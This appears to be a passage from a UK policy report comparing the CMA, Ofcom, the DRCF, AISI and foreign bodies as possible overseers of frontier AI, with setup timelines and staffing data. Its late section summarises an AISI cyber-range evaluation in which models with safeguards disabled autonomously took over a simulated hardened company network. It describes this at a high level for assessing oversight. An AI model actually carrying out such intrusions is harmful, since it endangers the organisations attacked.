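| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024 | Outside merger law: Microsoft had too little influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024 | Within merger law, but cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Outside merger law: the UK business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Outside merger law: Google had too little influence |
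| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Outside merger law: no change in who controlled OpenAI |

None of these reviews blocked or altered a deal, which is not in itself a failure, since merger control is supposed to clear harmless deals. The CMA also learned a lot about who finances frontier developers and who supplies their computing power, which an AI overseer would want to know. But it asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and took 15 months to decide that it had no jurisdiction. The partnership changed during that time, which made the question harder.

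The campaign group Foxglove noted that the CMA made its OpenAI decision only weeks after a former Amazon executive took over as its chair. A change of leadership like this can cast doubt on a regulator's ordinary work, even though the timing proves nothing about the decision.

### The change of chair and the growth steer

Marcus Bokkerink stepped down as CMA chair in January 2025, under pressure from ministers and about halfway through a five-year term. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair. Gurr has since become the permanent chair.

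Ministers openly defended the change, saying they wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said Bokkerink had recognised it was time to make way for somebody who shared the government's aims. Ministers have a reasonable case, because voters elect governments partly to improve the economy, and a publicly funded regulator has to choose somehow among hundreds of possible cases. The objection is that companies under investigation will learn to lobby ministers for a friendlier chair.

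In May 2025 ministers gave the CMA a new strategic steer. They asked it to favour growth and investment wherever it has discretion, and to think carefully about when to get involved in global issues, while recognising its independence. The CMA now lists how it is following each point of the steer, and says that in digital markets it acts only where it is better placed than other authorities. An AI overseer given similar advice might leave American developers to American regulators, even when nobody in the US was testing the model.

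The effect on the CMA's work is hard to isolate. Hobson, Caro and Pyrtek (2026), in *CMA's 5-Point Plan Signals Shift In Enforcement Priorities*, observe that earlier annual plans focused more on digital markets and complex mergers. They attribute the shift partly to the steer and partly to the CMA's new consumer powers. Gurr says the CMA began its own reforms in late 2024, before Bokkerink left. Under Gurr, the CMA also designated Google and Apple, imposed rules on Google and proposed to designate Microsoft, which would be unexpected if ministers had told it to leave technology companies alone.

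The voluntary commitments, the smaller unit and the constant talk of growth in the CMA's publications are softer signs that point the other way. Most likely, ministers influenced the CMA's priorities and manner without dictating its decisions in particular cases. That would still be a lot of influence over frontier AI, because an overseer's most important choices might be which model to test next and how long to delay a launch, and a chair could be more lenient on both without breaking any law.

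Giving the job to Ofcom or a new body would not remove this exposure, because ministers appoint Ofcom's chair and would probably appoint a new regulator's chair too. Parliament could reduce it by requiring a committee of MPs to approve the appointment and requiring ministers to publish their reasons for ending a chair's term early. Parliament could also state in the Act that growth does not outweigh the prevention of catastrophic harm.

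### How the DRCF works

The DRCF began in July 2020 with three members, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in April 2021. The founders' duties had begun to conflict. For example, checking users' ages protects children but requires personal data, while restricting how companies share data protects privacy but can strengthen firms that already hold a lot of it.

The forum has a chief executive and a small central team, and publishes an annual workplan. Its first full plan, for 2021–22, covered joint research on new technology, common approaches where the regulators' rules overlapped, and shared skills. Much of the everyday benefit is less formal. Dame Melanie Dawes, then Ofcom's chief executive, told MPs in 2023 that the members compared notes on what particular companies were like to deal with, within the legal rules on sharing information.

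As part of an early joint project on auditing algorithms, the forum published two papers in 2022, one on the benefits and harms of algorithms and another on how regulators might audit them. Dawes said the members wanted a single approach instead of four slightly different ones. An AI overseer could use some of that work when checking a developer's evidence, but auditing how a social network recommends posts is very different from testing whether a model can help to make a weapon.

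The forum's best-known service was the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot that opened in April 2024 with more than £2 million of government money. A business with a new product could submit a question that concerned at least two of the four regulators and receive a free joint answer. For example, a start-up building a chatbot for financial advice might ask how data protection and financial rules applied to it. The advice was informal, so it did not bind the regulators or excuse the business from obeying the law.

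The CMA's annual report says that a Thematic Innovation Hub followed, which gives innovators joint advice on AI agents, along with research on how existing rules apply to agents and how British businesses are adopting AI. These are useful to small firms that cannot afford separate legal advice on each of the four regulators' rules. Frontier developers can afford that advice, and a voluntary advice service does not show how regulators would cope with a developer that chose not to consult them.

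### Why a forum cannot hold a duty

The DRCF has no legal personality, so it cannot sign contracts, employ people or appear in court. If Parliament required developers to report dangerous incidents to the DRCF, the forum could not fine a developer that refused, and nobody could ask a court to make it act on a report it had ignored. A developer that objected to one of the forum's demands would not know whom to sue.

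The forum also cannot settle a disagreement between its members. Each regulator has to follow its own statutes, so the other three could not lawfully outvote it on a matter that Parliament had given to it alone.

A hearing in November 2023 showed how responsibility can remain unclear even when the forum's members cooperate well. Baroness Harding asked whether the developer of a language model would be liable if an app for children used it and a child was harmed. Ofcom's Yih-Choung Teh said the law focused on the service that people used, and that the developer's position would depend on the arrangement. Stephen Almond of the ICO said data protection law assigns responsibility separately for each use of personal data. Fletcher had already told the committee that the CMA's powers let it consider the whole chain from developer to consumer. These answers are compatible because each concerns a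 different law, but the regulators' cooperation did not make any of them responsible for the model.

To make the DRCF an overseer, Parliament would have to create a corporation with a board, staff, funding and a purpose, and give it powers to demand information and punish refusals. It would also have to provide for appeals and specify whose decision prevailed when the new body disagreed with one of its members. The result would be a new regulator, complicated by having four existing regulators help run it.

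### Proposals to strengthen the forum

*Digital regulation*, a December 2021 report by the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, recommended legal duties on regulators to consult one another, better arrangements for sharing information, and a stronger Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum with an independent chair. It also recommended a committee of both Houses to scrutinise digital regulation as a whole. The peers were concerned that a voluntary forum depends on the goodwill of whoever runs its member regulators, and that Parliament had no single place to question them.

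The government supported closer coordination but declined to put the DRCF on a statutory footing at that stage, preferring to let a young organisation develop. That was reasonable in 2022, when the forum was less than two years old and had shown no obvious failure. The argument is weaker for frontier AI, because no member holds the main powers that the forum would need to coordinate.

Parliament has since adopted part of the committee's idea by other means. The 2024 Act requires the CMA to consult Ofcom, the ICO and the financial regulators before using its digital markets powers in ways that could seriously affect their work. Financial law goes further by requiring the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, to coordinate, and by letting the PRA stop the FCA from taking certain actions that might threaten financial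 stability. A frontier AI law could similarly let one regulator make the final decision on a narrow class of dangers.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill in 2023, and again in 2025, to create a central AI Authority. It would look for gaps between regulators' responsibilities and make sure their approaches to AI were consistent. Such an authority could convene the DRCF and set its agenda, which would answer the complaint that nobody looks at AI as a whole. But it would do little about frontier models unless it could also require developers to hand them over, and Lord Holmes's authority is mainly meant to coordinate regulators.

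### Lead regulator, partner or neither

The CMA could be the lead regulator only if Parliament gave it a second purpose. Its legal tools and its experience with very large firms would suit the job, and it has met its nine-month deadlines for designation. But its purpose is to promote competition and protect consumers, and a duty to prevent catastrophic harm would fit poorly with a steer to favour growth and investment. The two purposes would also conflict in some cases. For example, if three developers agreed to hold back models above a certain level of capability until they had better safeguards, the CMA might have reason to welcome the agreement on safety grounds and investigate it on competition grounds.

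The same example shows how the CMA could be a valuable partner. It already invites businesses to contact it if they fear that competition law is preventing a beneficial collaboration, and it has published guidance on working together for environmental aims. It could do the same for AI safety, and tell developers which agreements it would not take action against. If the law allowed, it could also share what it knows about developers' deals with their suppliers of computing power.

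The DRCF could not lead frontier AI oversight, and its role would be limited to bringing together the regulators involved. It would be most useful when one event falls under several laws, as when Ofcom and the ICO opened separate investigations into Grok based on different duties. An AI overseer that joined the forum could agree with the other members on who should question the company first, so that the company would not have to answer the same questions three times.

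## Comparable cases in the UK and abroad

The Building Safety Regulator is the closest British precedent for an overseer that could hold back an AI model, because it makes companies wait for permission before they go ahead. Online safety law and digital markets law do not require companies to get permission before launching a product. Ministers also placed the Building Safety Regulator inside an existing regulator and later took it out.

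### The Building Safety Regulator

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. An independent review called for a new regulatory system for high-rise buildings. In January 2020 the housing secretary, Robert Jenrick, announced that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, would host the new regulator. He told MPs he had chosen HSE over a stand-alone body "precisely because it has the expertise and the capacity", and because it could start quickly (Hansard, *Building Safety*, 2020). HSE began work in shadow form that year, and ministers gave it £16.4 million to recruit staff and prepare (Hansard, 2020).

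The regulator opened its first service in August 2021, advising councils on fire safety in planning applications for tall buildings. In October 2023 it took over building control for higher-risk buildings, mostly blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. A developer cannot start work on one until the regulator has approved the design, a stage called gateway 2.

Philip White, who ran HSE's Building Safety Regulator until August 2025, told the Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that he had started with a blank piece of paper. By September 2025 nearly 400 people worked for the regulator or supported it from HSE's legal, finance and personnel teams, and it had registered 13,000 buildings. White also said that developers had improved. The planning service had once rejected or commented on more than half of applications, but by 2025 the figure was about 17%.

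Gateway 2 decisions, however, took much longer than the law allows. The limit is 12 weeks for a new building and eight for work on an existing one. In October 2025 the regulator's new chair, Andy Roe, told the same committee that the median decision took 43 weeks nationally and 48 in London. At the start of that month 152 new-build applications, covering 33,670 homes, were in the queue, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data, October 2025* (2025).

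Much of the delay came from how the regulator got its experts. For each application it assembled a team of inspectors and engineers, most of whom worked for councils, fire services or private companies and had other priorities. Assembling the team took six weeks, half the time the law allowed. Only about 450 people in the country had the highest class of inspector registration and were free to do the work. In early 2024, two organisations stopped providing building control, and about 50 projects, some almost finished, passed to the regulator without any of their records.

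Developers also sent in poor applications. In Hansard's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026), the committee's chair, Baroness Taylor of Bolton, describes a common fault in which an applicant's own computer model showed the ventilation pumping smoke into the fire exits. Rejecting such designs is the regulator's job, so a long wait or a low approval rate does not always mean it is failing.

### Why the government moved it

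Ministers announced in June 2025 that the regulator would leave HSE, and it became a separate public body under the housing ministry on 27 January 2026. They wanted an organisation concerned only with building safety, with clearer accountability to the ministry (UK Parliament's *Building Safety* (2026)). They also wanted it to become the basis of a single construction regulator, which the Grenfell inquiry had recommended. Roe argued that building safety would get more attention after the move because it would have its own board, whereas inside HSE it had been one item on the agenda of a board with many other responsibilities.

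That does show the weakness of a ring-fenced unit, but most of the causes of delay had little to do with HSE. A stand-alone regulator that borrowed its experts in the same way from the same small pool would probably have had a similar queue.

The timing of the recovery supports this. In 2024, while the regulator was still part of HSE, staff decided to recruit many more people, and monthly decisions rose from about 50 to 209 by August 2025. That summer the regulator also set up a unit with its own inspectors and fire engineers. A minister told peers in December 2025 that the unit had cut decision times by at least 20 weeks, according to Hansard's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)* (2025). All of this happened before the transfer. But the new leaders arrived when ministers announced the move, so the planned separation may have contributed.

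In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, the median approval for a new building took 20 weeks, and decisions on external repairs to existing buildings, such as replacing dangerous cladding, took 32 weeks (Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026)). Both were much faster than a year earlier but still well over the legal limits. The Building Safety Regulator had 183 live applications for new buildings and conversions, partly because developers had rushed to apply before a new levy began in October. It had 1,687 live applications across all types of work, according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026).

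A frontier AI overseer would have far fewer decisions to make, but even 20 weeks would be a very long wait for a developer that expected to launch in a month. Under the split model, an enforcer that relied on AISI for every technical judgment would have the same weakness as the Building Safety Regulator, which borrowed its experts. It would at least borrow them from one organisation, and Parliament could require AISI to supply them by a deadline.

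### Regulators with new work after Brexit

When the UK left the EU, several British regulators took over work that European institutions had done. The National Audit Office's *Regulating after EU Exit* (2022) examines three of them: the Food Standards Agency, the CMA, and HSE as the chemicals regulator. It is stronger evidence on extending an existing regulator's remit than a regulator's account of itself, because the auditors were independent and had access to staffing and budget data.

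The Food Standards Agency, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) all received extra money but still struggled to find specialists. The Food Standards Agency enlarged its risk assessment unit from about 10 people in March 2018 to 61 in February 2022, but had difficulty hiring toxicologists. HSE increased the staff of its chemicals division by 46% in 18 months. It reported that the division then spent a quarter of its time on training, and it expected to need another four years to reach full capacity. A quarter of the CMA's legal posts were vacant in March 2022, even though the CMA already had experience of competition law.

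The audit also provides direct evidence, missing from Ofcom's record, that new work displaced existing work. The Food Standards Agency had expected about 150 applications a year to approve products such as new foods and additives. By the end of the first year it was working on 428, many of them for foods containing cannabidiol, a cannabis extract. It temporarily stopped some of its policy work and moved the staff to applications.

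The regulators kept things running on the day the EU rules stopped applying, which was what ministers most wanted. This was possible partly because the government postponed some requirements and extended deadlines for others. HSE, for instance, extended approvals for some chemicals while it built the capacity to assess them. That was tolerable because European regulators had already approved the chemicals, whereas a new frontier model has no earlier approval to extend.

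The Public Accounts Committee found in October 2022 that the shortages were continuing. By then the government had asked all three regulators to model staff cuts, according to European Sources Online's *Regulating after EU Exit* (2022). A regulator may therefore lose the funding for a new duty while still having to carry it out.

### How AISI started

Ministers announced an AI taskforce with £100 million of funding in April 2023 (Computer Weekly, *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*). When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived that June, the responsible department employed one AI researcher. On 26 October, the prime minister announced that the taskforce would become a permanent institute (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*), and the institute opened the following week.

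By February 2024, ten months after the taskforce was announced, the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had begun testing models before their release. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to a progress report (AI Safety Institute, 2024). No other specialist team in the British cases discussed here grew so fast from almost nothing.

AISI could move quickly because it needed no Act, codes or appeals process, and developers had agreed to the tests. Its start is therefore good evidence that a new public body can acquire technical expertise quickly, but it does not show how long such a body would take to acquire legal powers and learn to use them.

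### The Independent Football Regulator

The Independent Football Regulator is the most recent British example of a new body with powers. The government set out its plan for the regulator in a white paper in February 2023, after financial crises at several clubs. The first bill lapsed because of the 2024 general election, and its successor became the Football Governance Act in July 2025. The part of the Act that creates the body, *The Independent Football Regulator*, allowed the government to transfer staff and property to it from the day of royal assent.

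In December 2025, less than five months later, the regulator gained the power to investigate unsuitable club owners, as City AM reported. Its main job, licensing, is taking longer. It published its final licensing rules on 1 July 2026. All 116 clubs in the top five divisions need a provisional licence for the 2027–28 season (both from Regulation Tomorrow's *Independent Football Regulator publishes final licensing rules and guidance*, 2026). The regulator aims to decide on applications by the end of May 2027 (Irwin Mitchell's *The Independent Football Regulator*).

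The football regulator's cost is uncertain. The previous government projected £10 million a year. When asked in December 2025 what the regulator had cost to set up, a minister referred MPs to the department's annual accounts (UK Parliament's *Independent Football Regulator*, 2025). In April 2026 clubs were complaining that the regulator would not show them a budget, and it had just hired Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, mainly to research a report on the state of the game (Inside World Football's *England's Football Regulator struggles to set a budget despite repeated requests*). RPC's *Publicly available documents from the Independent Football Regulator* shows that the regulator was consulting on its levy until 4 December 2026, so it had held powers for about a year before settling how clubs would pay for it.

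The regime for English football clubs is closer in scale to frontier AI oversight than online safety regulation is. But clubs, unlike AI developers, cannot threaten to leave the country. The football regulator can also hire accountants and lawyers who have worked on similar problems in other industries, whereas specialists who can test a frontier model are much harder to find.

### Bodies abroad that oversee models

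New York and the EU have each given a public body authority over the developers of advanced models, and each put that body inside a larger organisation.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will make rules, evaluate large developers and publish annual reports. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents to it.

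New York officials said that the placement builds on the department's existing work (*What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025)). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier version of the bill would have sent developers' safety documents to the state attorney general. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the attorney general will still be able to enforce some of the duties, so enforcement will be partly shared. According to another firm, Alston & Bird, the department's authority now extends to AI developers with no connection to finance. This is the nearest foreign equivalent to putting a frontier AI unit inside Ofcom or the CMA. It can support an argument that such a placement is politically possible, but the arrangement has no track record yet.

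The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the EU AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the EU's AI Act was in force, because it saw a need for a dedicated body at EU level (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026). The office alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), while national authorities check AI systems on the market.

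Developers of new general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the office could not enforce them for another year. During that year it advised on the rules, received information from developers and held technical discussions with them about compliance (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel developers to answer questions and, where necessary, give access to their models. Developers have until August 2027 to bring most models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

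Shortly before those powers began, the office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Critics doubted that this was enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Commission was expanding its staff as the powers took effect (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026)).

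### Bodies abroad that oversee uses

Germany gave its main AI Act role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms, post, energy networks and railways. This is a limited precedent for choosing Ofcom, because the role mostly concerns AI systems that companies sell or use in Germany, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU had kept the supervision of frontier models for the AI Office, so Germany did not have to decide whether a telecoms regulator could do it.

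The EU required its members to name their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025, and Germany missed the deadline. A ministry draft from September 2025 named the Bundesnetzagentur (BMDS, 2025). The cabinet adopted a bill in February 2026 (Gleiss Lutz, *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2026), and both chambers had approved it by 10 July (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026). The law took effect on 29 July, and the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it had taken on the role immediately. It monitors the market, handles complaints and is Germany's point of contact for the Act.

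In evidence to the German parliament, Kilian (2026) welcomed the choice because companies need equally strict supervision across the country. This is a serious concern in a federation of 16 states but has little bearing on Britain, where Ofcom, the CMA and any new AI regulator would all work nationally.

Spain created a specialised agency, AESIA. The cabinet approved its statute in August 2023 as part of a national recovery plan that also aimed to promote AI (ESMARTCITY, 2023). The government had already chosen A Coruña, in Galicia, as its seat, hoping to attract skilled workers and counter depopulation (ESMARTCITY, 2022). These aims are reasonable, but they are little help to other countries in judging whether a separate agency regulates better.

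Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, started in June 2024 and was to have 55 staff (Ministry for Digital Transformation, *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision*, 2025). It began working from a temporary building in A Coruña in February 2025 (Ministry for Digital Transformation, *The AESIA begins its on-site activity in the city of A Coruña*, 2025). That March it opened a competition for permanent posts. The panel was still scoring candidates a year later (AESIA, *Valoración provisional de la primera fase de concurso*, 2026), and the agency announced the results on 1 July 2026 (AESIA, *Resolución de la Dirección*, 2026). The British taskforce was announced, hired its researchers and began testing models in about the time Spain took to complete this one competition.

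### Setup times compared

The table measures time from the month a government publicly committed to a particular body. "First operation" means the first use of a significant function, which differs from case to case. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Body | Form | Decision | First operation | Months between | Staff at start | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building Safety Regulator | Extension of HSE, later separate | January 2020 | August 2021 (planning advice); October 2023 (approvals) | 19; 45 | – (nearly 400 by 2025) | Separate since January 2026; still missing legal time limits |
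| AISI | New, no statute | April 2023 | By February 2024 (testing) | 10 | One AI researcher in June 2023 | Tests models by agreement |
| Independent Football Regulator | New, statutory | February 2023 | December 2025 (investigating owners) | 34 | – | Rules final; first licences due by May 2027 |
| New York AI office | Unit in financial regulator | December 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 13 | – | Law not yet in effect |
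| EU AI Office | New unit in the Commission | January 2024 | August 2026 (enforcement) | 31 | – (140 by 2026) | Has full powers over new models |
| Bundesnetzagentur | Extension | September 2025 | July 2026 (legal powers) | 10 | – | Four months into the role |
| AESIA | New, statutory | August 2023 | June 2024 (launch) | 10 | – (55 planned) | Permanent posts awarded July 2026 |

AISI, the Bundesnetzagentur and AESIA each took ten months, but they had reached different stages by then, so the figures mean little by themselves. AISI had tested models, the Bundesnetzagentur had gained legal powers, and AESIA had opened but still had to recruit most of its staff. The starting dates are also debatable. Counting from the German cabinet's decision instead of the ministry's draft cuts Germany's figure to five months, and counting from the choice of A Coruña raises Spain's to 18.

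Seven cases would be too few to separate the effect of a body's form from the other influences on its timetable, even if the dates were perfect. For example, an election delayed the football regulator, and the EU fixed the AI Office's enforcement date in legislation.

The most serious difficulty is that governments do not choose at random between extending an existing regulator and creating a new one. Jenrick picked HSE because it was ready to start, while football had no obvious existing regulator to extend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using an existing regulator always saves six months. A complex regime takes 40 months with an existing regulator and 46 with a new one, and a simple regime takes 18 and 24. If governments give the complex regimes to existing regulators and create new bodies for the simple ones, extensions will take 40 months and new bodies 24, so extending a regulator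 will look 16 months slower even though it was faster in every case.

### Patterns that hold across the cases

The British cases look much more alike when timed from royal assent, which leaves out the years of argument before each Act. The Building Safety Regulator began approving designs 18 months after its Act, and the football regulator plans to decide on its first licences after 22 months. Ofcom's illegal content duties took 17 months, and the CMA's first conduct requirement took 24. These milestones are not equivalent, and only the football regulator is a new body, but they give no reason to think that a new body must add years.

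Writing rules and consulting on them seems to take much of that time. Germany was the exception because the EU had already written most of the rules, so the Bundesnetzagentur could take up its role the day after the law was published. For frontier AI, Parliament could put a few duties in the Act itself, such as giving testers access and reporting serious incidents. These duties could take effect within months, as the football regulator's power over owners did, while the overseer consulted on harder questions such as when to stop a release.

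Specialists were scarce in every type of body. HSE lacked toxicologists and later inspectors, and the CMA lacked lawyers. Neither an existing regulator's reputation and payroll nor Spain's creation of a specialised agency solved the problem. AISI's fast start suggests that how a body recruits matters more than whether it is new, although one case cannot prove it.

Regulators also underestimated their workload. The Food Standards Agency received nearly three times the applications it expected, and the Building Safety Regulator inherited 50 projects that nobody had planned for. A frontier AI regulator could know in advance how many developers it would oversee, but not how many models they would release or how many incidents they would report. It would need spare capacity from the start, which is easier to find in a regulator with hundreds of other staff, if those staff have relevant skills.

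AI oversight need not stay permanently with the regulator first chosen. Ministers moved the Building Safety Regulator out of HSE seven months after announcing the plan, and they needed no new bill because a 2023 Act already let them do it through secondary legislation (Hansard's *Draft Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions)* (2025)). A frontier AI Act could include a similar power, allowing ministers to move an AI unit out of Ofcom if the arrangement worked badly. The move would still take up managers' time. White warned peers that leaving HSE would be disruptive, and the Lords committee wanted the next step, the move to a single construction regulator, to wait until the Building Safety Regulator was making its decisions on time.

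## Technical staff and access to models

Ofcom employs about 60 AI specialists, so the common objection that sector regulators lack AI expertise is too sweeping in its case. A better objection is that they specialise in other kinds of AI, and someone who can judge an age check may not be able to judge whether a model could break into a well-defended company.

### Ofcom's AI specialists

In February 2026 Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the regulator had about 100 technology experts and about 60 experts in AI and machine learning. The 60 are probably part of the 100, since Ofcom (2025) gave almost the same figures in its AI strategy and counted the AI experts among the technology experts.

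Some of these people have built AI tools. Ofcom's examples include software that estimates age from an image, an app that checks speech for harmful content, and a program that adds invisible watermarks to pictures. In evidence to a Lords committee, Ofcom (2023) also mentioned recruits who had worked on fraud detection, voice cloning and age-progressed images of missing people. Others had audited machine learning systems for bias and robustness, which is the closest of these backgrounds to checking a developer's safety evidence. Ofcom's wider group of technology experts includes cyber security specialists, who could help interpret some tests of frontier models.

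Ofcom has also published a paper on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to see what harmful content it will produce. Its Online Safety Tech Lab planned to examine ways of detecting terrorist material. Ofcom also uses AI in its own work. An AI translator for broadcasting complaints freed the equivalent of seven full-time staff for other jobs, and Ofcom has built a tool to summarise consultation responses. If the same specialists build and maintain these tools, fewer than 60 of them are available for regulation.

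None of the work in these descriptions involves testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Parliament has not asked Ofcom to do that, so the gap is not a sign of poor management.

### Staff, money and computing power

AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for it, nearly twice that annual budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

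In the table below, a dash marks a missing figure. The amounts of money are not directly comparable, because AISI's budget covers the whole institute, while the amounts for Ofcom and the CMA each cover one area of work.

| Body | Technical staff | Annual money | Computing | Route to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | More than 100 | £66 million, before the new funding | Priority use of national facilities worth over £1.5 billion | Agreement with developers |
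| Ofcom | More than 100, about 60 of them in AI | £66 million for online safety (2024–25 estimate) | Online safety laboratory | Legal demands to services it regulates |
| CMA | – | £6.4 million for the Digital Markets Unit (2025–26) | – | Legal demands to firms it has designated |
| ICO | – | – | – | Legal demands about personal data |

AISI's budget matches Ofcom's estimate of what a year of online safety regulation costs, but AISI can concentrate it on a few models. The £1.5 billion is the value of a shared national programme that gives AISI priority, so AISI cannot spend it on anything else.

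Despite the missing figures, the CMA and the ICO both have technical staff. The CMA has a team of data scientists and engineers, separate from the Digital Markets Unit, and the ICO has technologists who advise on data protection. When asked about resources in February, William Malcolm of the ICO said that it could always do more with more resources, but worked within its budget. Given their purposes, neither body has had reason to build a team that tests models for hacking ability or knowledge of pathogens.

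Pay is a problem for all four. In 2025 AISI advertised technical posts at between £65,000 and £145,000, using a special allowance to top up ordinary civil service salaries. AI companies have advertised research jobs in London at well over £200,000, excluding shares. Ofcom has more freedom over pay than the CMA because its staff are not civil servants, while the CMA's are and come under the government's pay rules. In 2018 the government gave the ICO more flexibility on pay to help it keep expert staff. Parliament or ministers could do the same for whichever body oversees frontier AI, so pay is not a strong reason to prefer one over another.

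### A frontier evaluation in practice

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test so far. The test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers can attack safely. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the aim was to see whether a model could, by itself, find and exploit a way into a well-designed company network when nobody had deliberately left one open.

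The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate areas for office work, management and research, with many of the protections that security experts recommend. A model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and AISI gives it no help beyond the objective, which is to gain control of the research area. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts this range with the institute's earlier one, a small and weakly defended network that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete in April.

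AISI tested three OpenAI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier cyber ranges.

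At the median price, 12 runs cost about $2,000, so any regulator could afford the computing for a test like this. The expensive part was the range, which took five months to design, build and secure. The two newest models beat it the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A body that tests frontier models has to keep building harder tests, so it needs a permanent team instead of a consultant's report every few years.

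Interpreting the result takes nearly as much skill as producing it. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the limits that AISI set out in its report. Some of them mean the test may overstate the danger to real companies:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the product that the public uses.
- The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond.
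- AISI had turned off one of the protections in Windows because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

Other limits may have caused the test to understate what the models can do. Better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the model's performance, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The network was also small and, unlike most companies' networks, had no cloud services or real users, though it is hard to say whether that made the attack easier or harder.

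A regulator's specialist would have to judge how much each of these matters. The configuration mistake, for instance, might have saved the models a few hours or removed the hardest part of the problem. Lawyers could not tell which from a close reading of the report, so the regulator would need somebody who knew how attackers move through a network and could ask AISI to correct the mistake and rerun the test.

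The specialist would also need to understand the statistics. If a model succeeds on each run with probability *p* and the runs are independent, it succeeds 12 times in a row with probability p¹². This is below 5% when *p* is less than about 0.78, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is very probably above 78%.

A run of failures is much less informative. By the same calculation, a model that failed 12 times out of 12 could still have a success rate as high as 22%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten more attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and those attempts would cost $1,680 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. An enforcer would therefore be seriously wrong to treat 12 failures as proof of safety.

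### Age checks and recommender systems

Ofcom's technical assessments usually start from a more settled question. In 2023 it ran an internal pilot of a method for assessing software that estimates age from a face. The basic test is to show the software photographs of people whose ages are known and count its mistakes. In an invented example, software that accepts 300 out of 5,000 children as adults has an error rate of 6%, give or take less than one percentage point. Each photograph has a correct answer, though the tester still has to check that the photographs include a fair range of ages, skin colours and lighting.

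Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos a platform shows each user, are harder to assess. Ofcom's code on illegal content recommends that some services collect safety measurements when they test changes to these systems. A platform might show the old version to one group of users and a new version to another, then compare how often each group saw harmful posts. Ofcom would want to know who defined "harmful", how the platform chose the groups, and whether it left out any unfavourable measurements. Ofcom has commissioned outside research on how to do such evaluations well.

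Ofcom staff who had learned to ask those questions of social media companies could ask similar ones of AI developers. They would bring useful skills in statistics and experimental design, and a habit of doubting figures that a company has selected. This would give Ofcom an advantage over a new body that hired only model testers.

Two differences limit its value. Unlike age estimation software, a frontier model may pass a test by a method its testers never imagined, so they cannot list every correct and incorrect answer in advance. The tolerance for error is also much lower for frontier models. A safeguard that let through 6% of requests for help with a biological weapon would be a disaster, because people would keep asking until a request got through.

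### Whether a regulator can borrow expertise

AISI itself relies on outside expertise. The American security company SpecterOps helped it build Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the network's security design. A 2025 letter from DSIT, then AISI's parent department, describes close work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on AI with both civilian and military uses. Even the best-equipped public body in this field does not employ every kind of specialist it needs, so it would be unreasonable to demand that Ofcom or a new regulator do so.

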